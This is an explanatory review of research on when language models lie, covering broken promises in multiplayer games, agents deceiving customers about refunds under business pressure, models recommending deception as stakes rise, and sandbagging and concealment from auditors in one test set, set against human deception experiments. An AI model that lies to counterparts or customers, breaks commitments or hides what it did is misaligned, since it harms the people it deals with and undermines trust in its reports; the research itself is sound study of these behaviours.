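Most of these models are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three Claude 3 models, and the newest are fairly small open models from 2025. Newer models may lie more selectively. Models that did better on two reasoning tests also showed a larger gap in lying between the competitive and all-zero games, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.53. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lied more in the competitive game than the ordinary version did, and its lying rate fell further when lying could not help.

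### Breaking an assigned promise

*When Agents Lie* studied repeated games. The same group's *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games for three to five players. Each model received a prompt listing its own and the other players' public announcements, then gave its actual choice and a brief explanation.

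The researchers assigned the announcement instead of letting the model write it, and they worked through the possible combinations so that every model faced the same opportunities. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and a model may have little reason to treat a line in its prompt as a commitment.

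Models broke 56.6% of these announcements on average, and group size made almost no difference. The rates below are averages over the nine models and three group sizes.

| Game | How it works | Options | Announcements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | A volunteer gets 0; others get 1 if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 2 | 37% |
| Diner's dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so an expensive dish costs the others money | 2 | 51% |
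| El Farol bar | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Public goods | The group multiplies contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally | 6 | 55% |
| Weakest link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, and effort is costly | 6 | 61% |
| Tragedy of the commons | Each player keeps its catch unless the total is too large | 6 | 68% |

These rates can be compared with those of an agent that considers only payoffs. The most profitable choice depends on what the other players do, not on the agent's own announcement, so such an agent would keep its word only by coincidence. It would break about half of its announcements in a two-option game and five-sixths in a six-option game, or two-thirds on average. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% at every group size, which matches that average.

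Shi and colleagues sorted the lies by their consequences, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. A "win-win" lie benefits the liar without harming the group, and a "selfish" lie benefits the liar at the group's expense. An "altruistic" lie helps the group but not the liar, and a "sabotaging" lie helps neither. Models told a win-win lie in 72.9% of the cases where at least one was available. The corresponding rates were 38.4% for selfish lies, 27.7% for altruistic lies and 19.3% for sabotaging lies.

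Shi and colleagues take the gap between the first two figures to mean that most models are less willing to profit at others' expense. But some of the gap comes from how they count opportunities. In the weakest-link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort minus twice its own. Suppose the others announce 3 and the model has announced 5. Keeping its word would earn −1. Dropping to 2 would earn 2 and hurt the group, but dropping to 3 would earn 3 and hurt nobody. A model that took the best payoff would choose 3, and Shi and colleagues would count that as passing up a selfish lie.

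In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, every profitable lie is selfish. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B lied at every such opportunity in both games. These three models, at least, showed no sign of giving up a gain to spare the group.

Other models often broke promises when keeping them would have given a higher payoff. In the next table, the share of broken announcements that increased the model's payoff comes from the three-player games, and the other columns cover all group sizes. The final column is the share of lies in which the model did not acknowledge in its explanation any change from its announcement.

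| Model | Announcements broken | Of those, the share that paid | Of those, the share with no acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 91% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 77% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 69% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 56% | 47% |
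| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 49% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every three-player scenario of the bar game, including the half where doing so did not help it. So a high rate of broken promises can come from careful optimisation, as it seems to with GPT-5, or from a tendency to switch even when switching doesn't help.

Models also show some sign of considering risk. In the three-player volunteer's dilemma and bar game, half of the scenarios in each game offer a profitable switch. In the volunteer's dilemma, most of these switches mean backing out of a promise to volunteer, which loses 5 if the others back out too. In the bar game, most mean staying at home, which is safe. Models took 63% of the profitable switches in the volunteer's dilemma and 96% in the bar game. They may have allowed for the chance that other players were lying, but the difference could also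 reflect the moral overtones of "volunteering", which going to a bar lacks.

### Do models notice that they are breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 lies on a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 means the explanation either left out the model's announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a change. A score of 3 covers neutral phrases such as "changing my mind", and a score of 4 or 5 requires words such as "break promise" or explicit strategic reasoning.

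They conclude that most of the models broke promises without saying that they were doing so. That conclusion depends on how one treats a score of 3, which is given to neutral phrases. The lowest two scores account for 54% of all lies, but for most lies in only four of the nine models. If a 3 does not count as awareness, the conclusion holds for all nine.

The models gave short explanations with their answers, so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it. Some cases also look like mistakes. In one published example, Qwen3-30B announced a catch of 0 fish and then explained that keeping its commitment was optimal, but its recorded action was 5.

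### Lying to a customer for an employer

A customer-service agent that falsely says "our system can't refund your card" is much closer to a negotiator who misstates a value, because the claim is about what its own side can concede. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models in this role, on refunds, security deposits, insurance claims and five other kinds of dispute. In 64 cases, the written rules entitle the customer to something the company would rather not give.

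In the KnownLieBench benchmark, before the conversation begins, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only cases it gets right count towards the deception rate. This rules out ignorance as an explanation for a false denial. The question does not cover other false claims, such as an invented fee.

In the incentive condition, the agent's private instructions describe business pressure without mentioning lies. In the refund cases, they say that card refunds count against the agent's performance and that it should avoid issuing one "by any means available to you in the conversation". In the honest control, the instructions tell the agent to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. A GPT-5.1 judge then looks for false claims and must quote each one exactly.

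With the incentive, models lied in about a quarter of conversations on average. In the control, none of the 16 models with a reported figure lied in more than 2.1%. But the control also included a request for accuracy, so part of the increase could come from removing that request. Part could also come from models interpreting "any means" as permission to lie.

The average also hides wide variation between models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 told no lies under the incentive, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 lied in less than 2% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half. The rates also depend on which lies are counted. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Leaving out the lies in these conversations lowers the rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with the necessary records.

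### When the customer is easier to fool

KnownLieBench also varies how likely a lie is to work. GPT-4o mini plays the customer and begins with low, medium or high trust in the agent. A trusting customer tends to accept a plausible explanation, while a wary one often looks up the policy.

Lies succeeded much more often when the customer's initial trust was high. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, about 18% of lies succeeded with low-trust customers and 58% with high-trust customers. The share of lies that customers detected fell from 72% to 32%. But across all 18 models, the frequency of lying stayed at about 24% to 25% whatever the customer's initial trust.

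An agent that weighed its chances of being believed would lie more to a trusting customer than to a wary one. But nobody told the agent how trusting the customer was, so it had to infer this from the conversation. It might have lied in its first reply, before the customer had said anything sceptical. A wary customer may also ask more questions, giving the agent more opportunities to lie, which could hide a lower rate of lying per message.

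The difference in trust also shrank over time, because each customer carried its memory and trust through 14 cases. Among customers who faced DeepSeek-V4-Pro, those who began at 0.85 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 fell to about 0.21 on average, almost exactly where the low-trust customers began. So the flat rate shows that models did not adjust to trust they had to detect for themselves. They might still adjust if the prompt described the customer as gullible.

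### Gain, chance of success, or neither?

Many models lie more when they have something to gain. Nearly all of the promises that GPT-5 broke were ones it stood to gain from breaking, but other models also lied when they gained nothing. These experiments mostly compare some gain with none, so they provide little evidence on whether a larger gain produces more lies. Experiments with human senders and receivers have varied the size of the gain.

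The evidence is mixed on whether models lie less when a lie is less likely to succeed. Eleven models lied less when the rules made a lie useless, but models did not lie less to customers who were likely to catch them. The most likely explanation is that models consider a lie's chance of success when the prompt states it but are poor at inferring it from the other party's behaviour. This is a conjecture, because the two findings also come from different models and tasks. If it is right, a sceptical counterpart in a negotiation would catch more of a model's lies but would not deter many.

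For a few models, neither factor seems to matter much, at least in customer service. GPT-5.5 told no lies even when explicitly instructed to deceive the customer, and Claude Opus 4.8 told almost none. In the condition for a profitable lie, their c exceeds any gain on offer. This may not hold in games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, earlier models from the same two companies, broke more than half of their assigned promises when the prompt framed the situation as a strategic game.

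## Do larger rewards in the prompt produce more lies?

A model that tells the truth when haggling over groceries might lie when negotiating an office building lease. The lease has higher stakes, but "stakes" can refer to several quantities, and one can increase without the others.

The amount at stake in a deal can grow while everything else stays in proportion. If the seller's cost of 60 and the buyer's limit of 100 are in thousands of dollars, the joint surplus is $40,000 instead of $40. A prompt can also promise the model itself a reward, such as a bonus for closing a sale. The model cannot spend the money, so any effect would have to come from what it learned in training about how people behave when they are paid. The harm to the other side is separate from both amounts. In a fixed-sum negotiation, a lie that the buyer believes costs the buyer exactly what the seller gains, but a seller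 who hides faulty brakes to get another $100 for a car may do far more than $100 of damage.

A manager who keeps pressing an agent for results over a long working relationship may also tempt it to lie, but that pressure doesn't necessarily change any payoff in the deal.

### Multiplying every payoff

Suppose every payoff in a negotiation becomes k times as large. The condition for a profitable lie then rearranges to

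$$k\,[\,p \cdot g - (1-p)(l + F)\,] > c$$

where, as before, p is the chance that the other side believes the lie, g the gain if it does, l the loss if the deal fails, F the loss in later dealings and c a fixed reluctance to lie. The bracket is the expected profit from lying before any reluctance. If c is zero, k has no effect on whether the left side is positive, so a negotiator who cares only about payoffs makes the same choice over $40 as over $40,000.

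Larger stakes can change whether a seller lies once its reluctance, c, is above zero. Take a seller with p = 0.8, g = 10, l = 20 and F = 0. The bracket is 8 − 4 = 4, so the lie yields 4k. If c = 10, the seller lies only when k is above 2.5. It rejects the lie at k = 1, where the lie yields 4, and tells it at k = 3, where the lie yields 12.

The switching point depends heavily on p:

| Chance that the buyer believes the lie | Expected profit at k = 1, before reluctance | With c = 10, the seller lies when k exceeds |
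|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | never |
| 0.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1.4 |

In the first row, the lie loses money on average, and raising the stakes increases the loss. So larger payoffs should increase lying only where the lie was already profitable but reluctance kept the speaker from telling it.

An experiment measures the lie rate across many negotiators, or many runs of a model, which may differ in their reluctance to lie. If reluctance c is spread evenly from 0 to 40 and p is 0.8, 10% of sellers lie at k = 1, 30% at k = 3 and all of them at k = 10. But if half of the sellers have no reluctance and the other half would never lie, the rate is 50% at every k. A flat lie rate therefore doesn't prove that the liars ignored their payoffs.

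A seller's reluctance to lie may also grow with the harm to the buyer. When p is 0.8, the lie costs the buyer 10 with probability 0.8 and the whole surplus of 20 with probability 0.2, so the buyer's expected loss is 12. A seller who weighs that loss a third as heavily as its own subtracts 4 from the expected profit of 4. The net gain is then zero for any k, so even a slight fixed reluctance will keep this seller honest in a deal of any size.

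### A bargaining game with a fine for lying

We know of no experiment that multiplies the payoffs in a bargaining prompt and then counts the lies, or that does the same in a sender-receiver game, where one player has private information and another acts on a message about it. Such experiments may exist. Comparing existing benchmarks is no substitute, because they differ in much more than the size of their payoffs.

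The closest study, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), varies the penalty for lying but not the sum at stake. Pairs of agents split 100 tokens. Each agent had a private valuation and, after three rounds of discussion, reported a valuation to the game, which divided the tokens in proportion to the two reports. If the true values are 20 and 60, honest reports give the first agent 25 tokens and the second 75. If the first agent also claims 60, it gets 50. The study counted a report as a lie if it overstated the agent's value by more than 10%, and the penalty for a misstatement was 0, 80 or 250.

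This penalty works like c in the formula, since the liar incurs it whether or not anyone believes the claim. A penalty of 250 exceeds the whole pot, so it makes any lie unprofitable.

Across 5,400 negotiations, the penalty affected lying more than any other setting the researchers varied. The average slope of the lie rate across a setting's levels, ignoring direction, was 0.250 for the penalty and 0.112 for the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. One caption in the paper ranks the instructions first, but its table contradicts this. In the five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, lying fell almost to zero at a penalty of 250.

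The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly reacted, with a slope of −0.022 compared with −0.16 to −0.40 for the reasoning models. Its average lying rate of 9.5% was not unusually high (Claude's was 11.9%). Zaman and colleagues suggest that it was not working out the trade-off that the penalty creates, which would explain why changing the payoffs in the prompt had little effect. This explanation fits its record with assigned promises, many of which it broke without gaining anything.

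The game also varied the ratio between the two private values, from up to 3 to about 100, and this barely changed the lie rate (0.034). The size of the gain could still matter, because widening the gap gives one agent more reason to lie and the other less. At a ratio of 3, the low-value agent gets 25 tokens by being honest and could gain at most 75 more by lying, while the high-value agent could gain at most 25 more. At a ratio of 100, those limits are about 99 and 1. The limits add up to 100 in both cases, so the average lie rate across the two agents could stay flat even if both followed their incentives closely.

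### A multiplier on the seller's goal

Another task in the same study tests reward size more directly. A model played a seller with a private product sheet that listed known defects, and a scripted buyer asked it five factual questions. Fixed rules classified each answer as accurate, misleading or false. The incentive setting attached a multiplier to the seller's existing objective, and it hardly changed the share of misleading or false answers (a slope of 0.010). Product quality had a larger effect (a slope of 0.087), and at the worst quality level a truthful answer would have ruined the sale. The models seem to have responded a little to whether a lie was useful and almost not at all to the stated value of success.

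Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt does nothing unless it changes the structure of the task. They warn companies against relying on lines such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric". But the result is also consistent with models that respond sensibly to payoffs. Multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change the best choice, so a perfect payoff-maximiser would also have ignored the multiplier. The models responded to the bargaining penalty because it changed which choice was best.

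The lying rate stayed about the same as the multiplier rose. This counts more clearly against a moderate, fixed reluctance to lie, because a model with that reluctance should have lied more at higher multipliers. But the test was small, with 75 conversations per model at each incentive level, and the buyer never bargained over the price.

### When honesty costs $1,000 or $100,000

Some evidence suggests that models are less likely to choose honesty when it costs more money. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, wrote a set of moral dilemmas called DoubleBind. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise. The researchers set the raise at six levels from $1,000 to $100,000, asked the model to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, and recorded the probability it assigned to each.

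The models were Gemini 3 Flash and small and medium-sized open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. When they had to answer immediately, the honest option was more probable about 80% of the time, but its probability tended to fall as the loss from being honest grew.

This differs from multiplying every payoff, because only the liar's gain changes. The teammate loses the same credit whether the raise is $1,000 or $100,000. Even a negotiator with no moral reluctance could switch to lying as the raise grew, provided the losses from getting caught stayed fixed. The experiment also measures what a model recommends to a user, and the lies it recommends might differ from the lies it would tell.

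Rewording the dilemma also often turned a deceptive recommendation into an honest one, but seldom changed a recommendation that was already honest. Models tended to favour whichever option came last. Letting them reason first made honesty more likely, whereas Yuan and colleagues point out that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. Many deployed agents reason before they reply, so the effect of a large sum on immediate answers may overstate its effect on those agents.

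*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. The payoffs were penalties, which the experimenters multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, the opposite of what one might expect, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a weak and inconsistent pattern. Switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed a model's behaviour, although the payoffs stayed the same. Defecting is not lying, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's temptation grows in proportion to the payoff.

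### Large numbers as a source of error

A change in behaviour at high stakes could come from confusion rather than temptation. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models made consistent choices when dividing 100 points. In an investment task, the model divided the points between two assets that were equally likely to be the one that paid out. In a sharing task, it divided them between itself and a stranger. The exchange rates from points to dollars changed over 25 rounds.

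A consistency index summarised each set of 25 choices, with 1 meaning that some stable set of preferences could explain all of them. The researchers then multiplied the dollar rates by 10, 100 and 1,000. This kept the ratio between the two assets' rates the same, so it gave no reason for choices to become less consistent. Consistency fell for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but not for the other three models.

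| Payoffs multiplied by | Qwen's consistency when investing | Qwen's consistency when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Every decline from the first row is statistically significant except the one from 0.994 to 0.991. Human averages in comparable investment tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980, so at the largest stakes Qwen was less consistent than people usually are.

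A model that handles large numbers badly could make more false statements by mistake when more money is at stake. Mistakes should sometimes understate a seller's cost, whereas tactical lies would nearly always overstate it. Writing the same price in cents instead of dollars would also help to distinguish errors from lies, since it changes the size of the number but not the value of the deal.

### Promising the model money

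*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also tried removing the payment rule from the prompt, which made no substantial difference to consistency in any of the four models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found a similar lack of response in a larger test. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. One version of the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment.

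Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model to act as a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise. Each average covers 3,680 attempts, so chance could easily produce a gap of half a point. Some p-values in the paper's regression tables are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages are enough to rule out a large effect.

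This result is limited evidence about lying. Belotti and colleagues argue that a model has no effort to hold back, so money can't make it try harder. But a seller that can write either "this cost me 60" or "this cost me 80" has a choice, and a promised bonus could affect that choice even if the same bonus has no effect on sudoku performance. The experiment also offered only one amount, so it compares a bonus with no bonus, much as the games with all payoffs set to zero compared some gain with none.

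### Harm to others

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, treated stakes as possible harm. They had GPT-4o rate the seriousness of each situation from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with existing scores for deception by Llama 3.3 70B in five sets of test prompts.

Deception rose with the rating in two sets, one built to elicit lies and one in which the model could deliberately underperform on a test. The relationship was unclear in a role-playing set and in MASK, a benchmark in which prompts pressure models to contradict what they otherwise say is true. Deception fell as the rating rose in the fifth set, which tests whether a model tells an auditor about a possible rule violation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest the model was more likely to report violations that were larger in scope.

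The prompts differed in much more than their seriousness, so none of these correlations isolates the effect of stakes. GPT-4o may also have rated some MASK prompts as serious because they pressured the model to lie. Llama 3.3 70B did not respond to the fine in the bargaining game, so its results are weak evidence about models that do respond to payoffs. Still, the audit result is what we would expect if models are more reluctant to lie when the harm is greater, and experiments on people have found something similar.

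### Gneezy's sender-receiver game

Economists have varied the payoffs from lying much more directly in experiments with people. Uri Gneezy introduced the standard design in *Deception* (2005). As *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes it, both players know that there are two ways to divide some money, but only the sender knows the amounts. The sender tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver chooses. A sender who wants the option worse for the receiver has a reason to lie.

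Gneezy ran three versions with different payoffs. The lying rates below are the ones later work usually quotes. Each payoff pair lists the sender's dollars first.

| Option that is better for the receiver | Option that is better for the sender | Liar's gain | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 10 | 10 | 52% |

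Raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 while the liar's gain stayed at $1 cut lying by more than half. Raising the gain to $10 while the loss stayed at $10 tripled it. Between the top and bottom rows, both amounts rose from $1 to $10, and lying rose from 36% to 52%. This comparison is closest to a larger fixed-sum deal, where the liar's gain and the receiver's loss grow together, and lying rose much less than when only the gain grew.

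In this game, a sender who expects to be disbelieved can mislead by telling the truth. Later versions avoid this by giving the receiver no decision to make. In the version used in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (2018), a true report earns both players 10 cents, while a false one earns the sender 15 cents and the receiver 5. In the formula, p is then 1, the lie carries no risk, and lying is worthwhile whenever the extra 5 cents outweighs the sender's reluctance to lie.

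Many people refuse to lie for gains like this. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 8,728 decisions from 65 versions of the game. The table groups these decisions by who gains from the lie.

| Effect of the lie | Men who were honest | Women who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the liar, harms the other person | 36% | 44% |
| Helps both | 26% | 29% |
| Harms the liar, helps the other person | 76% | 83% |

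People were honest less often when the lie also helped the other person, which again suggests that they avoid lying partly out of concern for the victim. But the rows come from different experiments, with different amounts of money and different participants. More than a quarter of people also told the truth when a lie would have benefited everyone, which concern for a victim can't explain. They seem to have been reluctant to lie as such, and c stands for that reluctance.

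### Why the human results disagree

Ann Tenbrunsel's *Misrepresentation and Expectations of Misrepresentation in an Ethical Dilemma* (1998) is the study of people that most resembles a negotiation. Researchers usually cite it for the finding that larger incentives lead to more misrepresentation, which agrees with the bottom two rows of Gneezy's table.

Other experiments find little effect of money, and most of these use a different task. In the best-known version, as Capraro describes it, participants roll a die in private and are paid the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. The experimenter pays, so lying has no individual victim. The gain from lying also depends on the roll, and a participant can lie a little by reporting a two as a four. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined many studies of this kind and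 found that people lie surprisingly little and that higher stakes hardly change what they report. Abeler and his colleagues attribute this to a wish both to be honest and to look honest.

The wish to look honest could explain why money has so little effect on lying. Someone who reports the most profitable number looks suspicious, and probably more so when it pays $50 than when it pays 50 cents. Agne Kajackaite and Gneezy tested something close to this in *Incentives and Cheating* (2017). They compared a die-roll game with one in which participants only had to think of a number beforehand, so nobody could expose a lie. Larger payoffs led to more lying in the second game but not in the die-roll game.

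*The Truth About Lies* (2019), a meta-analysis by Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig, did find that dishonesty depends on the size of the reward and on whether others bear the cost. It covered sender-receiver games as well as die rolls, coin flips and self-marked puzzles, and the authors note that these tasks sometimes lead to different conclusions. Both meta-analyses also rely partly on comparing separate studies, and an experiment that pays $50 may have different participants and a different setting from one that pays 50 cents. Gneezy's three versions avoid this problem because they differ only in their payoffs.

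A lie in a negotiation harms someone else, as in the sender-receiver game. It may also go undetected, as in the game played in the mind, because a buyer may never learn what the item cost. The human evidence therefore suggests that lying will increase somewhat as a deal gets larger, and will increase more when the speaker's gain grows faster than the other side's loss.

Models may not follow this pattern, because the money goes to a user and the loss falls on someone the model knows only through text. But the results from DoubleBind and the audit prompts agree in direction with Gneezy's. Models recommended honesty less readily when only the gain from deception grew, and Llama 3.3 70B concealed less when the potential harm was greater. If negotiating models behave the same way, multiplying every amount in a deal by a thousand might change their lie rate very little, while adding a large commission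 to an otherwise unchanged deal could change it more.

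## Do models lie less when they will deal with the same party again?

A seller who hopes to supply the same buyer every month has more to lose from a lie than one about to leave town. This loss in later dealings is F in the condition for a profitable lie. It depends on how likely another deal is and on whether the buyer learns the truth.

### How later deals deter a lie

Take the seller with a cost of 60 and the buyer who would pay 100. An honest deal at 80 gives the seller 20, and a believed claim that the cost was 80 raises this to 30. Suppose that after each deal there is a chance d of another one just like it, and that a buyer who catches the seller lying never comes back. The later honest deals are then worth, on average,

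$$F = 20(d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots) = \frac{20d}{1-d}$$

If another deal is as likely as not, F is 20. If the chance is 90%, F is 180.

Suppose also that the buyer always learns the true cost once a deal is done. A lie that the buyer believes then gains 10 today but loses F. When d is above one third, F is more than 10, so the lie loses more than it gains, even if the buyer is certain to believe it.

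If the buyer never learns the cost, however, the seller can repeat the lie in every deal and gain 10 each time. The prospect of more deals multiplies both the gain from being believed and the loss from being disbelieved by 1/(1 − d), so the seller still needs a two-in-three chance of being believed.

| Chance of another deal | Value of later honest deals (F) | If the truth always comes out, the lie pays when p exceeds | If the truth never comes out, the lie pays when p exceeds |
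|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 6.7 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 20 | never | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 180 | never | 2/3 |

In this example, repetition deters lying only if the lie can be discovered before the next deal. Repeated games with announcements should therefore favour honesty, because players learn of a broken announcement as soon as the round ends. The effect may well be weaker in real price negotiations.

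Exposure doesn't guarantee honesty either. Folk theorems in game theory show that players who care enough about the future can sustain many patterns of conduct, including both honest dealing and permanent distrust. If the buyer ignores everything the seller says, honesty earns the seller nothing, and neither side has a reason to change.

### When both sides know which deal is the last

Suppose the buyer and seller will make exactly ten deals and both know it. F is zero in the tenth deal, so the seller lies whenever a one-time seller would. The buyer expects this and discounts the seller's claims in the tenth deal, whatever happened in the first nine. Honesty in the ninth deal therefore doesn't make the seller more credible in the tenth, so F is zero in the ninth deal too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier deal.

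The backward induction argument needs strong assumptions. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing someone committed to reciprocating can keep players cooperating until near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also fails when a single encounter has several stable outcomes, because the players can then reward good conduct by choosing a better outcome in the last round.

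People behave roughly as this weaker version of the theory predicts. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had participants play 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. Experienced participants typically cooperated until a few rounds before the end and then defected, and they planned to defect earlier as they gained more experience. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when a random draw decided whether a game continued than when the game had a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. Neither experiment measured lying.

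### A long conversation about one deal

If the buyer and seller of a car never meet again, F is zero no matter how long they haggle. Exchanging more messages lowers p, because the buyer has more chances to check a claim, but a longer negotiation over one deal is not repeated play.

Ying and colleagues ran a short and a long version of their bidding contests. In the short version, each agent submitted one proposal to the client. In the long version, the two bidders talked for several turns and could challenge each other's claims. The instructions for these baseline runs did not mention deception, and the agents had not yet revised their strategies in response to earlier contests.

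The six models told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of the short sessions, and the seven pairings did so in 80% to 92% of the long ones. With 50 scenarios, a difference of four percentage points is two scenarios. The average number of false claims per session was also nearly the same, at 3.3 in the short sessions and 3.2 in the long ones. Because the long sessions had more turns, the agents may have lied less often per turn, but we can't tell from the published figures, which seem inconsistent. A single proposal has only one turn, so the share of turns with a lie should equal the share of sessions with a lie, but the paper gives 36% and 86% for Grok 4.

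Cross-examination by a rival thus did little to reduce the number of lies per session.

### Ten rounds with the same partners

*When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, did test real repetition, over ten rounds. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran 20 trials for each combination of game and group type. In each round, the five agents first planned privately what action to take, what to announce and how to react to the others. They then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions. The assessments they carried into the next round included a trust score from 1 to 5.

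The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were already in the agent's private plan, calculated from the paper's breakdown.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
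| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the weakest-link game, where everyone does best if all choose the highest effort, but broke most of those it made in the volunteer's dilemma.

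In the four cases with the highest rates, agents had planned almost all of their breaks. The paper's introduction adds GPT-5.2 in the bar game to this group, but the paper's table implies only 32%.

The planning prompt may have encouraged some of this. It has separate questions for what the agent intends to do and what it will say in public, which suggests that the two can differ. Plans also predicted actions poorly in some games. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced something other than its planned action about 20% of the time, and in over 90% of those cases it then did what it had announced.

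### What changed over the rounds

Averaged over the 18 combinations of game and model, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. The average barely changed from the fourth round on.

| Broken announcements, first round → tenth round | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
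| El Farol bar | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Public goods | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest link | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

The prompts make this a test of memory more than of foresight, so it is weaker evidence that repetition reduces lying than it seems. They never state the number of rounds, and the first planning prompt does not mention that there will be a second.

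In the diner's dilemma, each of five diners earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, while a lone diner who orders the expensive dish earns 6.8. Breaking an agreement to order the cheap dish therefore gains a diner 3.8 once, but loses 1 in every later round if the others respond by ordering the expensive dish from then on. A payoff-maximiser would keep the agreement only if the chance of another round was above about 79%. The models had no such chance to consider in the first round, and their later behaviour was a reaction to having seen one another's announcements prove false.

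For the same reason, the experiment cannot reveal a last-round effect. The average rate was 46% in the ninth round and 44% in the tenth, but the agents were not told that the tenth was the last.

Models that became more honest did not always treat the other players better. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 almost stopped announcing one contribution and making another, but its average payoff settled at about 5, which is what players get when nobody contributes. It was truthfully announcing that it would contribute little or nothing. Claude's payoff in that game rose from 5.00 to 6.07, against a maximum of 7.50 if everyone contributed everything, so its honesty did come with some cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, however, Claude kept ordering the expensive dish and only became more open about it. Similarly, a seller might stop inventing costs and instead say truthfully, "I won't go below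 95", which gives the buyer better information without lowering the price.

In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents kept lying even though they rated their trust in one another at about 1.2 out of 5. In at least 90% of cases, they promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. The expensive dish pays more whatever the others order, so a promise that nobody believed had no effect on an agent's payoff. Claude mostly stopped lying under the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone do not explain the difference between the models.

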